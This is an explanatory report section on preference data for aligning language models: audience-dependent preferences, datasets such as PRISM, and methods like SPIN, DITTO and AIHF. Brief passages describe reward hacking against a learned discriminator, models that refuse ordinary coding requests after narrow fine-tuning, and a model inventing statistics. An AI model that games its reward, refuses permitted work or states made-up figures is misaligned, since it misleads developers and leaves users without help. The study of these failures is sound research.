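Average value is arguably no better a standard. It assumes that a lay reader's 10 and a specialist's 10 mean the same, which nobody can check, and it lets a few people with extreme reactions outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to those people could be dangerous, but their example also gives a strong reason to worry about the alternative. In it, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little reading but leaves poorer students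 without information on how to pay for college.

### How much people disagree

Three datasets show how preferences vary between people. They differ in whom they asked, who wrote the prompts and how the answers came about.

| Dataset | People | What they judged | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations that they started | In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time |
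| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000 in five countries | Four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts | 21 models' answers matched 41% of people's preferences |
| Community Alignment, dataset | 3,603 in the same countries | 233,319 comparisons, with four answers on offer | At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts |
| Infinity-Chat | 25 for each item | 750 single answers and 500 pairs, for 50 prompts | Models' scores fit human ratings less well where people disagree |

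*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants first completed a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI. Each then held up to six conversations with models: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. In the first turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because participants wrote their own prompts, they judged the answers as users and did not have to guess what another reader wanted.

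Survey participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should share their values (54 on average, with a wide spread). They still disagreed when they asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists.

The 45% figure is less dramatic given that choosing among four answers at random would give 25%. It also mixes the two kinds of difference, because a participant who finds two answers equally good may still move one slider a little higher, and this looks the same as a firm preference. PRISM provides little evidence about depth because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and of the three vaccine explanations above, only the one for the child is that short.

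In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India using answers that deliberately differed in their values. For most prompts, people saw a balanced answer, two answers that leaned towards opposite values, and the default answer from a Llama model. The values came from a long-running international survey and contrasted secular with traditional values, and self-expression with economic and physical security. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", one person may want an answer that affirms their faith and another a secular one. Most people's choices averaged out near the balanced position, but every country had substantial groups on each side. Almost all of the models' answers in English were secular and favored self-expression.

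Some of that spread could be chance. Each person answered about 14 prompts on these values, or seven per pair if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three written answers would typically score about 0.15 from the center on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey is better evidence that the models covered a narrow range than that 59% of people have firm preferences outside it.

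This narrowness limits what models can learn from rankings. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included an answer with traditional values. When they asked the model for four answers "that represent diverse values", 60% did. They then trained models to favor each of the four values, using prompts from PRISM and having GPT-4o pick the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on the usual candidates barely changed the models, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied candidates, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged the answers in both training and testing, so these figures show that models can learn a preference this way, but not that people would notice the change.

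Labelers for the Community Alignment dataset saw one default answer and three deliberately varied ones in the first turn, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median labeler completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so a developer has much more data about each person.

Infinity-Chat, which Jiang and colleagues built from the open-ended queries described earlier, has the most judgments per item. For each item, 25 annotators either rated an answer from 1 to 5 or said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. For some pairs, their choices were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. People who found the two answers equally good would have had little reason to choose the strong options, so at least some of this disagreement is probably due to differences in what people want.

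Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The match was clearly worse for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the annotators. Part of this drop is expected even if the scores are just as accurate for these answers, because small random errors easily change the order of answers with nearly the same average rating. The drop still matters in practice, because a reward model that scores two equally good answers differently will train the policy to favor one of them for no reason.

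They also report that one model's answers to the same prompt are usually very similar, which would leave labelers few real alternatives. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this similarity shows. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed the similarity threshold of 0.8, simply because they answered the same prompt. The original answer pairs still passed it two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which is consistent with the success of the request for diverse values.

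### Naming the reader in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to state the assumed reader in the prompt. A prompt such as "Explain how vaccines work to a nursing student" makes both demonstrations and rankings easier to interpret. In the 60/40 example, labelers who judge for a lay reader would all choose the plain answer, and those who judge for a specialist would all choose the technical one.

Current models follow such instructions imperfectly. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer 400 "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Other people then judged which level each explanation suited. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the explanations seemed to be for high school. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also picked answers from web pages for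 each level, and these matched 79% of the time. In another study, readers at all three levels found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their needs than the web answers.

Models newer than GPT-4 also have trouble with finer distinctions. Panigrahi and August had several models write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, which rose at every step for 46% of the questions. The amount of information in its answers rose at every step for 33%. These tests are strict, since one wrong step out of four counts as a failure, and neighboring levels such as postdoctoral and senior researcher may not need different answers. The models were much better at adding length. DeepSeek-V3.1 made each version longer than the last for 99% of the questions.

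*Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) found that models adapted their explanations to the public and to experts, but that good explanations for experts were harder to produce. Its researchers suspect that smaller models were trained on too little professional, jargon-rich text. If they are right, money for demonstrations would be better spent on specialists' answers than on more answers in plain language.

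A label such as "expert" can also mislead a model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) audited six models' advice to twelve invented people on how to quit smoking. The models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than they gave novices, including facts about prescription drugs. A lung specialist who smokes may know a drug exists without ever having considered taking it. The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise alone may not explain the gap. Still, a prompt that states what the reader needs ("a nurse who wants to quit") is safer than one that states only a profession.

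A developer who names the reader in every training prompt gets cleaner data, but most users never describe themselves, so the developer still has to decide what the model should do with a prompt that doesn't name the reader. The layered answer is a reasonable default for explaining vaccines. When the possible answers differ more, the model could instead ask who the explanation is for.

### Several references, tagged by audience

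A developer can also pay for one reference answer per audience, but each answer needs a tag identifying its audience. Suppose the data contain untagged plain and technical explanations in the proportion of the readers, 60 to 40. A model that learns these proportions gives a lay reader the plain answer 60% of the time and a specialist the technical answer 40% of the time. The average value is then $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 5.2$, which is worse than always giving the plain answer (6) and much worse than always giving the layered one (8). Matching the writers' variety does no harm when all answers suit the reader, but it lowers the average value when they don't. If the answers are tagged and the model knows its reader, the value is 10.

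Training data with a separate answer for each kind of reader could look like the 40 *ELI-Why* questions that have one chosen web answer for each level, though Joshi and colleagues collected these as a benchmark and did not train on them. Writing for three audiences roughly triples the amount of writing, and a nurse who writes well for students may not know what a ten-year-old finds clear. It makes sense to pay for the extra writing where audiences are few and known in advance, as in health information or teaching, and where a wrong guess about the reader does harm.

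### Tagging rankings and adapting to a person

For rankings, the corresponding remedy is to record who made each choice, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. This takes almost no effort, and a developer can then train a reward model that scores the same answer differently for different people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that when one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, a reward model with one shared score rates the two answers about equally, and neither user gets what they want.

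Learning a separate reward model for every person would take far too many comparisons. A method called LoRe therefore learns a few scoring functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ that everyone shares, and only a set of weights for each person $u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

One function might score simplicity and another technical detail, and the child and the student would give them opposite weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on this by separating preferences shared by the whole population from those particular to one person, and reports better predictions than LoRe.

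Even with shared functions, a new user has to supply some choices first. When *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested its method on summaries of Reddit posts, it allowed 50 comparisons for each new user. The median PRISM participant made 19, and few ordinary users would make even that many. Reward models also have limited accuracy in predicting individual users' preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model scored below 76% in every domain, and larger models were not consistently better.

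The tag identifies the labeler, who may not be the intended reader. If a nurse ranks one set of explanations for a child and another for a student, a model of "the nurse's preferences" mixes the two. For paid labelers, a note on the intended reader would often be more useful than their identity. The identity is most useful when labelers judge answers to their own questions, as in PRISM.

When nobody recorded either, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tried it on data in which labelers had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompt and answer explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only one kind of judgment, but 53% when it was trained on the mixture. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that unrecorded factors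 affected the judgments, though it wouldn't identify those factors.

They also chose answers by the low end of the range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output, the reward model then ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, down from 25.1% with an ordinary reward model, and it predicted helpfulness almost as well. Choosing this way would also favor the layered vaccine answer, provided the model estimated the ranges correctly. That could be difficult, because the method treats the scores of two answers as independent, but the reader who gives the plain answer a 0 also gives the technical answer a 10.

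Other systems adapt without rankings from the user. *ExPerT* (2026) describes one that estimates a person's expertise from the wording of each query and from how they type, then adjusts the explanation. This avoids a fixed label, since the same person can be an expert on one query and a beginner on the next. But a wrong estimate is hard for the user to notice. For example, a nurse who receives the child's explanation can't see that the system classified her as a beginner.

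Users can also choose the level of an answer themselves. A professor may want a simple definition of a term from her own field, which a system couldn't predict from a record of her expertise. In Panigrahi and August's study, 13 of the 16 participants valued the slider's flexibility, and 7 stated the level they wanted in follow-up messages, 4 of them before they had seen the slider.

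## What information a dataset of written answers leaves out

A dataset of demonstrations omits more than the intended reader. For the vaccine prompt, it contains only the prompt and the nurse's finished text. A labeler who ranks answers supplies some of the missing information, and researchers have also tried to recover part of it from the demonstrations.

### How good the answer is

A dataset of written answers doesn't record how good each answer is. Suppose a nurse explains vaccines on a quiet morning and tides at the end of a double shift. The second answer may be worse, but the dataset stores both in the same form, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives their tokens equal weight. A developer can pay a reviewer to grade the answers and remove the worst, but plain SFT doesn't use the grades of the remaining answers.

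The nearest thing to a quality score in SFT is frequency. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, work this out for a simple case with a fixed list of possible answers. If higher-scoring answers are exponentially more probable, as in preference training, the writers' shares, which SFT teaches the model to match, imply scores that differ by

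$$R_i - R_j = \beta \log \frac{n_i}{n_j}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of demonstrations that use answer $i$. If 40 of 100 writers start with the mechanism and 10 use questions and answers, the first approach scores $1.39\beta$ higher. But writers may start with the mechanism only because their textbooks did, and readers may like the questions and answers just as much.

### What a worse answer looks like

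The nurse's demonstration doesn't mention the false idea that vaccines kill viruses already in the blood. Nothing in the data shows that an explanation based on that idea is worse than hers, or that it is much worse than a correct but dull one. A comparison includes the worse answer, and the labeler can also record how much worse it is, as Meta's labelers did.

The lack of bad answers matters most where a small change makes an answer unsafe. The nurse may tell a parent that a mild fever for a day or two is normal, but her answer doesn't show how much more reassuring it could be before a parent might ignore a serious reaction. Li, Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that, for safety in general, demonstrations alone are a poor way to teach exactly where permitted behavior ends. Two similar answers, one acceptable and one slightly too reassuring, would show where that limit is better than two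 good answers that are both far from it.

### Which words matter

Suppose the nurse writes "A mild fever is common", and two models each give the word "mild" a probability of 10%. The first gives 80% to "slight", a harmless synonym, while the second gives 80% to "high", which would be false and frighten a parent. Both models have a loss of 2.3 on this word, and a training step lowers the logit of "high" in the second model by as much as it lowers the logit of "slight" in the first.

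Training on written answers corrects a harmless synonym as strongly as a medical error. A labeler who compared two models' sentences, one with the synonym and one with the error, would have a clear reason to prefer the first.

### The drafts and the reasons

The nurse may have opened with a paragraph about antigens, then deleted it because she decided a parent would stop reading. She may also have looked up which salts a vaccine contains and left most of them out. The dataset doesn't include the deleted paragraph, which is an example of a worse opening, or her reason for deleting it.

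Some developers already pay for this information. When an expert revises a draft after reviewers comment on it, as in GDPval, keeping the drafts and comments costs almost nothing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss a similar case in robotics, where a person improves a robot's movement and the robot's software can treat the improved version as preferred to the original. A draft and its revision could form a preference pair in the same way.

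In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) had 16 people write emails with a GPT-4 draft in front of them, and found that they often changed nearly half of the draft. A dataset that stores only the finished emails leaves out what these people disliked about the drafts.

### How to recover from a mistake

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the writer's preceding tokens. In use, it predicts from its own preceding tokens, including any mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, point out that SFT is a form of behavior cloning, in which a program learns to copy what an expert did in each situation. A known weakness of behavior cloning is distributional shift, in which the program's own actions lead it into situations that the expert never met. For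 example, a self-driving car trained only on good drivers has little data on how to return from the edge of the road.

Suppose the model begins an answer with "Vaccines kill viruses that". The nurse who wrote the demonstrations never wrote this, so they don't show how to continue from it. The best continuation would correct the mistake, but the most probable one may complete the sentence and explain how vaccines kill viruses.

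A rough calculation shows how much recovery can matter. If the model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, it makes at least one mistake in 26% of 300-token answers. If it recovers immediately, an answer contains 0.3 bad tokens on average. If it never recovers, every token after the first mistake is bad, and the average rises to 41.

The second case is too pessimistic for most language models, because their pretraining text includes many corrections and arguments. Developers can also let a model write whole answers and train on the result. Sun and van der Schaar note that this is easy with text, because each new situation is the old text plus one token, whereas a car has to drive to reach a new situation. On-policy rankings already compare answers the model wrote, so the data include its mistakes and what it wrote after them.

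### Whether the model knows what the writer knew

A nurse writing a demonstration might state that two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective. If the model learned this figure in pretraining, imitating her answer teaches it to use a fact it has learned. If it didn't, training encourages it to state exact figures without any basis. The dataset can't show which of these happens because that depends on the model, so the same sentence may be useful for training one model and harmful for another.

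*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes a common conjecture that fine-tuning models on new knowledge teaches them to hallucinate, meaning to state false things as if they were facts. It credits the conjecture to John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg, among others, citing both from 2023.

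They tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, with short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" To find out which facts the model could already recall, they gave it ten different sets of worked examples for each question and collected its most probable answer to each, plus 160 random samples. If none of these answers was correct, they counted the fact as unknown, as they did for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

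The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them all and became worse at answering other questions. The relationship was close to linear. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% made up of known facts it had learned.

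The table shows test accuracy after training on only one kind of fact. The last two columns cover just the test questions that the base model had always answered correctly with its most probable answer.

| Base model's answers to the training questions | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
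| Sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over facts it didn't know, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. Training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time gave the best overall results. For a developer who buys demonstrations, this suggests testing which facts the model already knows before deciding which ones the writers should cover.

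The experiment supports the conjecture for short questions and long training. It measured hallucination by wrong answers, and a model can hedge more in a paragraph about vaccines than in a one-word answer. Fifty training passes is also more than most developers would use, although Ouyang and colleagues used 16 for InstructGPT.

Later research helps explain the harm. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training data answered unfamiliar questions. If those demonstrations gave exact figures, the model will too. This suggests writing demonstrations that express uncertainty wherever the model lacks the fact, but a nurse can't do that unless someone has first tested what the model knows. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that after a model learns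 a new fact, the names in it also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

*Gradual Learning* (2024) reports a widespread view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and cites a study that found SFT mainly teaches style. If this is right, a developer who hires an immunologist to write about rare diseases may get a model that has learned the immunologist's confident tone but few of the facts.

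Rankings can help if they are on-policy, meaning they compare the model's own answers. When the model invents a figure, a labeler who checks it can prefer an answer that admits uncertainty. Rankings of other models' answers do less to prevent such inventions. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO on ready-made answers may also introduce facts the model doesn't have, though they did not test this.

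### Counting pairs and bits

Each ranking can supply only a small amount of this missing information. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers, so a full ranking without ties can provide at most $\log_2 K!$ bits.

| What the labeler supplies | Possible results | Most bits | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 2 answers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking of 4 answers | 24 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Ranking of 9 answers | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 |

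Labelers' mistakes reduce these amounts. If a labeler picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, one comparison provides only 0.28 bits of information about which is really better.

A written answer contains far more information than a ranking. If the model gives each of the nurse's tokens a probability of 25% on average (the geometric mean), each token provides 2 bits and a 300-token answer provides 600, more than 30 times the maximum for a ranking of nine answers. But most of these bits concern wording, such as whether she wrote "shot" or "injection", or put the fever before the sore arm. Her choice among the four approaches in the earlier example accounts for about 2 bits. Even if she also made 30 decisions about which facts to include, at one bit each, more than 560 bits would remain for wording. The SFT loss adds up all the bits without separating the few that concern quality.

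Counting pairs overstates the information in a ranking because the pairs are not independent. If a labeler puts A above B, B above C and C above D, these three choices determine the other three pairs. Independent choices on all six pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of them form a consistent order. With nine answers, independent choices on all 36 pairs could provide 36 bits, almost twice the maximum for a ranking.

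One error can also affect several pairs. If the labeler overlooks a false claim in A and ranks A first instead of last, all three pairs that include A are wrong. In a ranking of nine, the same oversight would make eight pairs wrong. The pairs also share one prompt, one labeler and one guess about the reader, so 36 pairs from a single ranking are much less varied than 36 comparisons on different prompts.

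### A demonstration as a choice

A demonstration may contain more information about quality than SFT uses. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, made by someone who tends to choose options with a higher reward. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(c)}}$$

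where $\beta$ now measures how reliably the person picks the better options. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $C$ contains everything that the person could have done instead. If people always chose the best option, a comparison would show that one answer is at least as good as one other, whereas a demonstration would show that it is at least as good as every other possible answer. With 1,000 possible vaccine explanations, the nurse's choice would imply 999 comparisons. They would be even less independent than pairs from a ranking, because they all follow from one choice, and they wouldn't put the other 999 explanations in any order.

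Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the choice can reveal that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path also reveals that they want the robot to reach the goal, because they could have shown many paths that don't reach it.

A written answer doesn't show which other answers the writer considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about these options can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. The nurse may never have considered a question-and-answer format, and she may have left out T cells because she had forgotten how they work. If the developer assumes that she considered and rejected these options, the model learns preferences that she doesn't have. With a ranking, the developer at least knows which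 answers the labeler saw.

SFT uses the implied comparisons only one token at a time, since it never has the model write a complete answer of its own. Considering complete answers doesn't automatically help, because Sun and van der Schaar show that matching the writers' distribution over whole answers gives exactly the SFT objective when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is taken in the same direction as in the loss for several approaches above. Reversing the direction changes the objective, but training then requires the probability that the writers would have given each of the model's own answers, which nobody knows.

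One workaround is to train a second model to distinguish demonstrations from the first model's answers, and to use its scores as a reward. But Sun and van der Schaar warn that this can lead to reward hacking, in which the first model gets high scores without writing better answers. This is a serious risk because the writers and the model always differ in ways unrelated to quality. If the nurse writes "shot" and the model writes "injection", the second model can recognize her answers from that word alone. In an ordinary ranking, models have usually written all the candidates, so this shortcut is less available.

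### Self-play with a large set of demonstrations

SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, generates comparisons directly from an SFT dataset. It starts with a model that has already been through SFT:

1. The model writes an answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Each prompt then has a pair of answers, and the method labels the one from the dataset as the winner.
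3. Training on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO gives a new model.
4. The new model writes fresh answers, and the process repeats.

Chen, Deng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts and a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small openly available model. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, mostly in the first two. Two more passes of ordinary SFT instead added less than 1 point. From the second round on, the model also scored higher on average than one trained with DPO on about 62,000 additional pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

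In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer says it has no current figures and that buses have been the most popular. The SFT model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, the model gave no percentages and said it lacked the latest statistics. Treating the dataset's answer as the winner thus penalized this specific fault of the SFT model.

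It may seem wasteful to label every model answer as a loser, including the good ones. In theory, though, the model doesn't move away from every answer that it gives. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution in round $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the writers', perfect training gives

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls the size of each step. Take the earlier model that starts with the mechanism 97% of the time, when only 40% of writers do. With $\lambda = 2$, its share falls to 83% after one round and 64% after two. Training stops when the model's distribution matches the writers'. SPIN can therefore correct a model that has drifted away from its demonstrations, but Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations set a ceiling on its performance.

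These results are limited evidence about human-written answers to open-ended requests. The paper describes the dataset as human-annotated, but it consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Those models were stronger than the one in training, so the dataset's answer was probably better in most pairs. Also, the six benchmarks cover areas such as school mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. On MT-Bench, a chat test closer to open-ended requests, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10.

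The size of the improvement may also depend on the setup. When Li, Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN on another fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the average score on the same six benchmarks rose only from 59.46 to 60.35.

### Comparisons from a handful of demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues wanted a model to write like one particular person, who might supply fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, also treats each demonstration as better than the model's answers, but it keeps answers from earlier rounds and ranks them below the current model's answers, with each newer version above the older ones. In each batch of training pairs, 70% compare a demonstration with a current answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an older answer, and 10% compare a newer model answer with an older one. With seven demonstrations and ten answers per prompt, a single round gives 70 pairs of a demonstration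 and a current answer.

The first two tests below covered ten authors each. For each author, every method had seven texts, and GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like another text by that author. In the third test, the 16 participants in the email study each supplied four demonstrations and then chose between emails without knowing which method had produced them. The figures are the percentage of comparisons each method won. SPIN, SFT and DITTO used Mistral 7B.

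| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | not tested |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

DITTO beat SFT in all three tests, so the demonstrations contained information that SFT had not used. SPIN did worse than SFT here, so generating comparisons is not enough by itself. One likely reason is that SPIN replaces the reference model after every round. When Shaikh and colleagues made DITTO do the same, its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. Generating all the model's answers at the start, instead of refreshing them during training, lowered the win rate from 70.1% to 57.3%.

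The DITTO researchers also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference data. One of them wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of model answers. DPO on 500 pairs from the original model performed far worse than DITTO with the four demonstrations, apparently because none of the original model's answers resembled what this person wanted. Even with pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, DPO would have needed more than 500 to match DITTO. The result is striking, but it comes from one person, who had helped develop the method, and each win rate is based on only 20 pairs of outputs.

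The method assumes that the person's demonstration is better than the model's answer. That assumption is unusually safe in these tests, because when the aim is to write emails in a person's own style, that person's emails are the best examples almost by definition. It is less safe for the nurse's vaccine explanation, because people's answers are no longer reliably better than those of strong models. Whenever the model's explanation is better than hers, the method ranks the two in the wrong order and trains the model to write worse.

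Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can surpass its demonstrator under a certain condition. But their derivation assumes that the demonstrator's answers have the highest possible average reward, which nothing can surpass. The proof is therefore relevant only when this assumption is false, and in that case some of the generated pairs may be in the wrong order.

Training so heavily on a few texts also made the models often refuse to write computer programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by sending general requests to the original model.

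### Learning from demonstrations and rankings together

Standard RLHF trains the reward model on rankings alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues also use demonstrations. Their method, AIHF, alternates between improving the policy against the current reward model and updating the reward model. The update from rankings is the usual one. The update from demonstrations follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{demo}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x, y_{\text{demo}}) - \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x, y_{\text{model}})\big]$$

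which raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's current answers. Once the two kinds of answer are alike, the terms cancel on average. This update still relies on the demonstrations being better as a group, but labelers' rankings can correct it where they aren't.

AIHF weights demonstrations and rankings differently from RLHF. Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrations of the vaccine answer start with the mechanism and 10 start with a comparison, but labelers prefer the comparison in three of four rankings. In Li, Zeng and colleagues' simplified analysis, RLHF adds the scores from the two sources regardless of how much data each has, so the mechanism's share falls from 90% to 75%. AIHF counts each demonstration and each ranking as one piece of evidence, so the share becomes $(90 + 1)/(100 + 4)$, or 87.5%.

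Four rankings are weak evidence, so the smaller change seems sensible. But the calculation also counts each writer's choice to start with the mechanism as evidence that doing so is better. If the writers did so out of habit, the four rankings may be the only evidence of what readers prefer, and AIHF gives them little weight.

One test compared AIHF and RLHF on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using 10,000 demonstrations for each method. With 5,000 rankings, AIHF scored 1.17 and RLHF 0.71. With 10,000 rankings, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so AIHF's advantage was larger when there were fewer rankings. A separate reward model, rather than people, scored the answers. The demonstrations were the preferred answers from an existing set of comparisons between model outputs, so a labeler had already judged each one better than an alternative. New answers from paid writers would not have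 had that check.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, AIHF averaged 64.75 on the same six benchmarks as SPIN, compared with 63.19 for DPO. Its reward model averaged 72.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the right answer a higher score, compared with 71.2% for a reward model trained on rankings alone. The improvement came almost entirely from reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. On the two chat categories, which are closest to open-ended requests, AIHF's reward model was about 1 percentage point less accurate.

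## What information a dataset of rankings leaves out

When a nurse ranks two vaccine explanations, the dataset records the prompt, the two texts and her ranking. It leaves out the reason for her choice, her opinion of the one she preferred and the explanation she was hoping to see. Developers can pay labelers to supply some of this information.

### Answers that nobody saw

Labelers who rank answers cannot choose one that no model has written. Suppose the best explanation for a worried parent opens with the parent's likely fears, and the model opens that way once in a thousand attempts. A labeler who ranks nine answers then has less than a 1% chance of seeing such an opening. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. A model can still learn from such comparisons, even when every candidate is wrong.

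Developers can widen the range of candidate answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's labelers compared answers from two different models, which could differ in their training data and strengths. Meta also generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best one, and included that answer in the data for supervised finetuning. This finds good answers that labelers never saw, but only if a model generates them and the reward model scores them highest.

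Editing removes this limit. Meta's labelers could edit the preferred answer themselves or tell the model what to improve and let it revise its own text. An edit also makes the comparison more precise. If the nurse adds a closing sentence about when to call a doctor, the original and edited answers are identical up to that sentence. The probabilities of the shared opening cancel out in DPO's loss, so training concentrates on her addition. Two explanations written independently differ in almost every sentence, and most of those differences did not affect her choice.

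Edits have problems of their own. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected edits of 14,461 model answers for NVIDIA. One group of labelers wrote feedback on each answer and another group edited the answer. At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. In a sample of answers that had both a bad edit of this kind and a later good one, the bad edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33. The researchers suspect that editors preferred deleting text because it is easier than writing it.

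A model trained on the good edits with SFT returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Editors had kept most of each original answer, so copying it gave the model a low loss on most tokens. Wang and colleagues fixed this by training a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged answers, and then using reinforcement learning. They also left out answers that most labelers had rated "not helpful", because these needed a complete rewrite. Editing therefore works best when the model's original answer is already fairly close to a good one.

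### No absolute level

A labeler who has to choose between two explanations that both wrongly claim vaccines kill viruses already in the blood will probably pick the clearer one. The dataset records this choice exactly as it would record a choice between two excellent explanations.

The reward model has the same gap. Its scores have no natural zero, and even adding a different constant $b(x)$ for each prompt leaves its loss unchanged:

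$$\big(r(x,y_w) + b(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + b(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

A score of 2 for a vaccine explanation and 1 for a mortgage explanation doesn't establish that the vaccine explanation is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the demonstrations' average score to zero, which fixes one constant for the whole dataset but not the offsets in score between prompts. Those offsets are probably modest in practice, since the same network computes all the scores, but the comparisons can't be used to check this.

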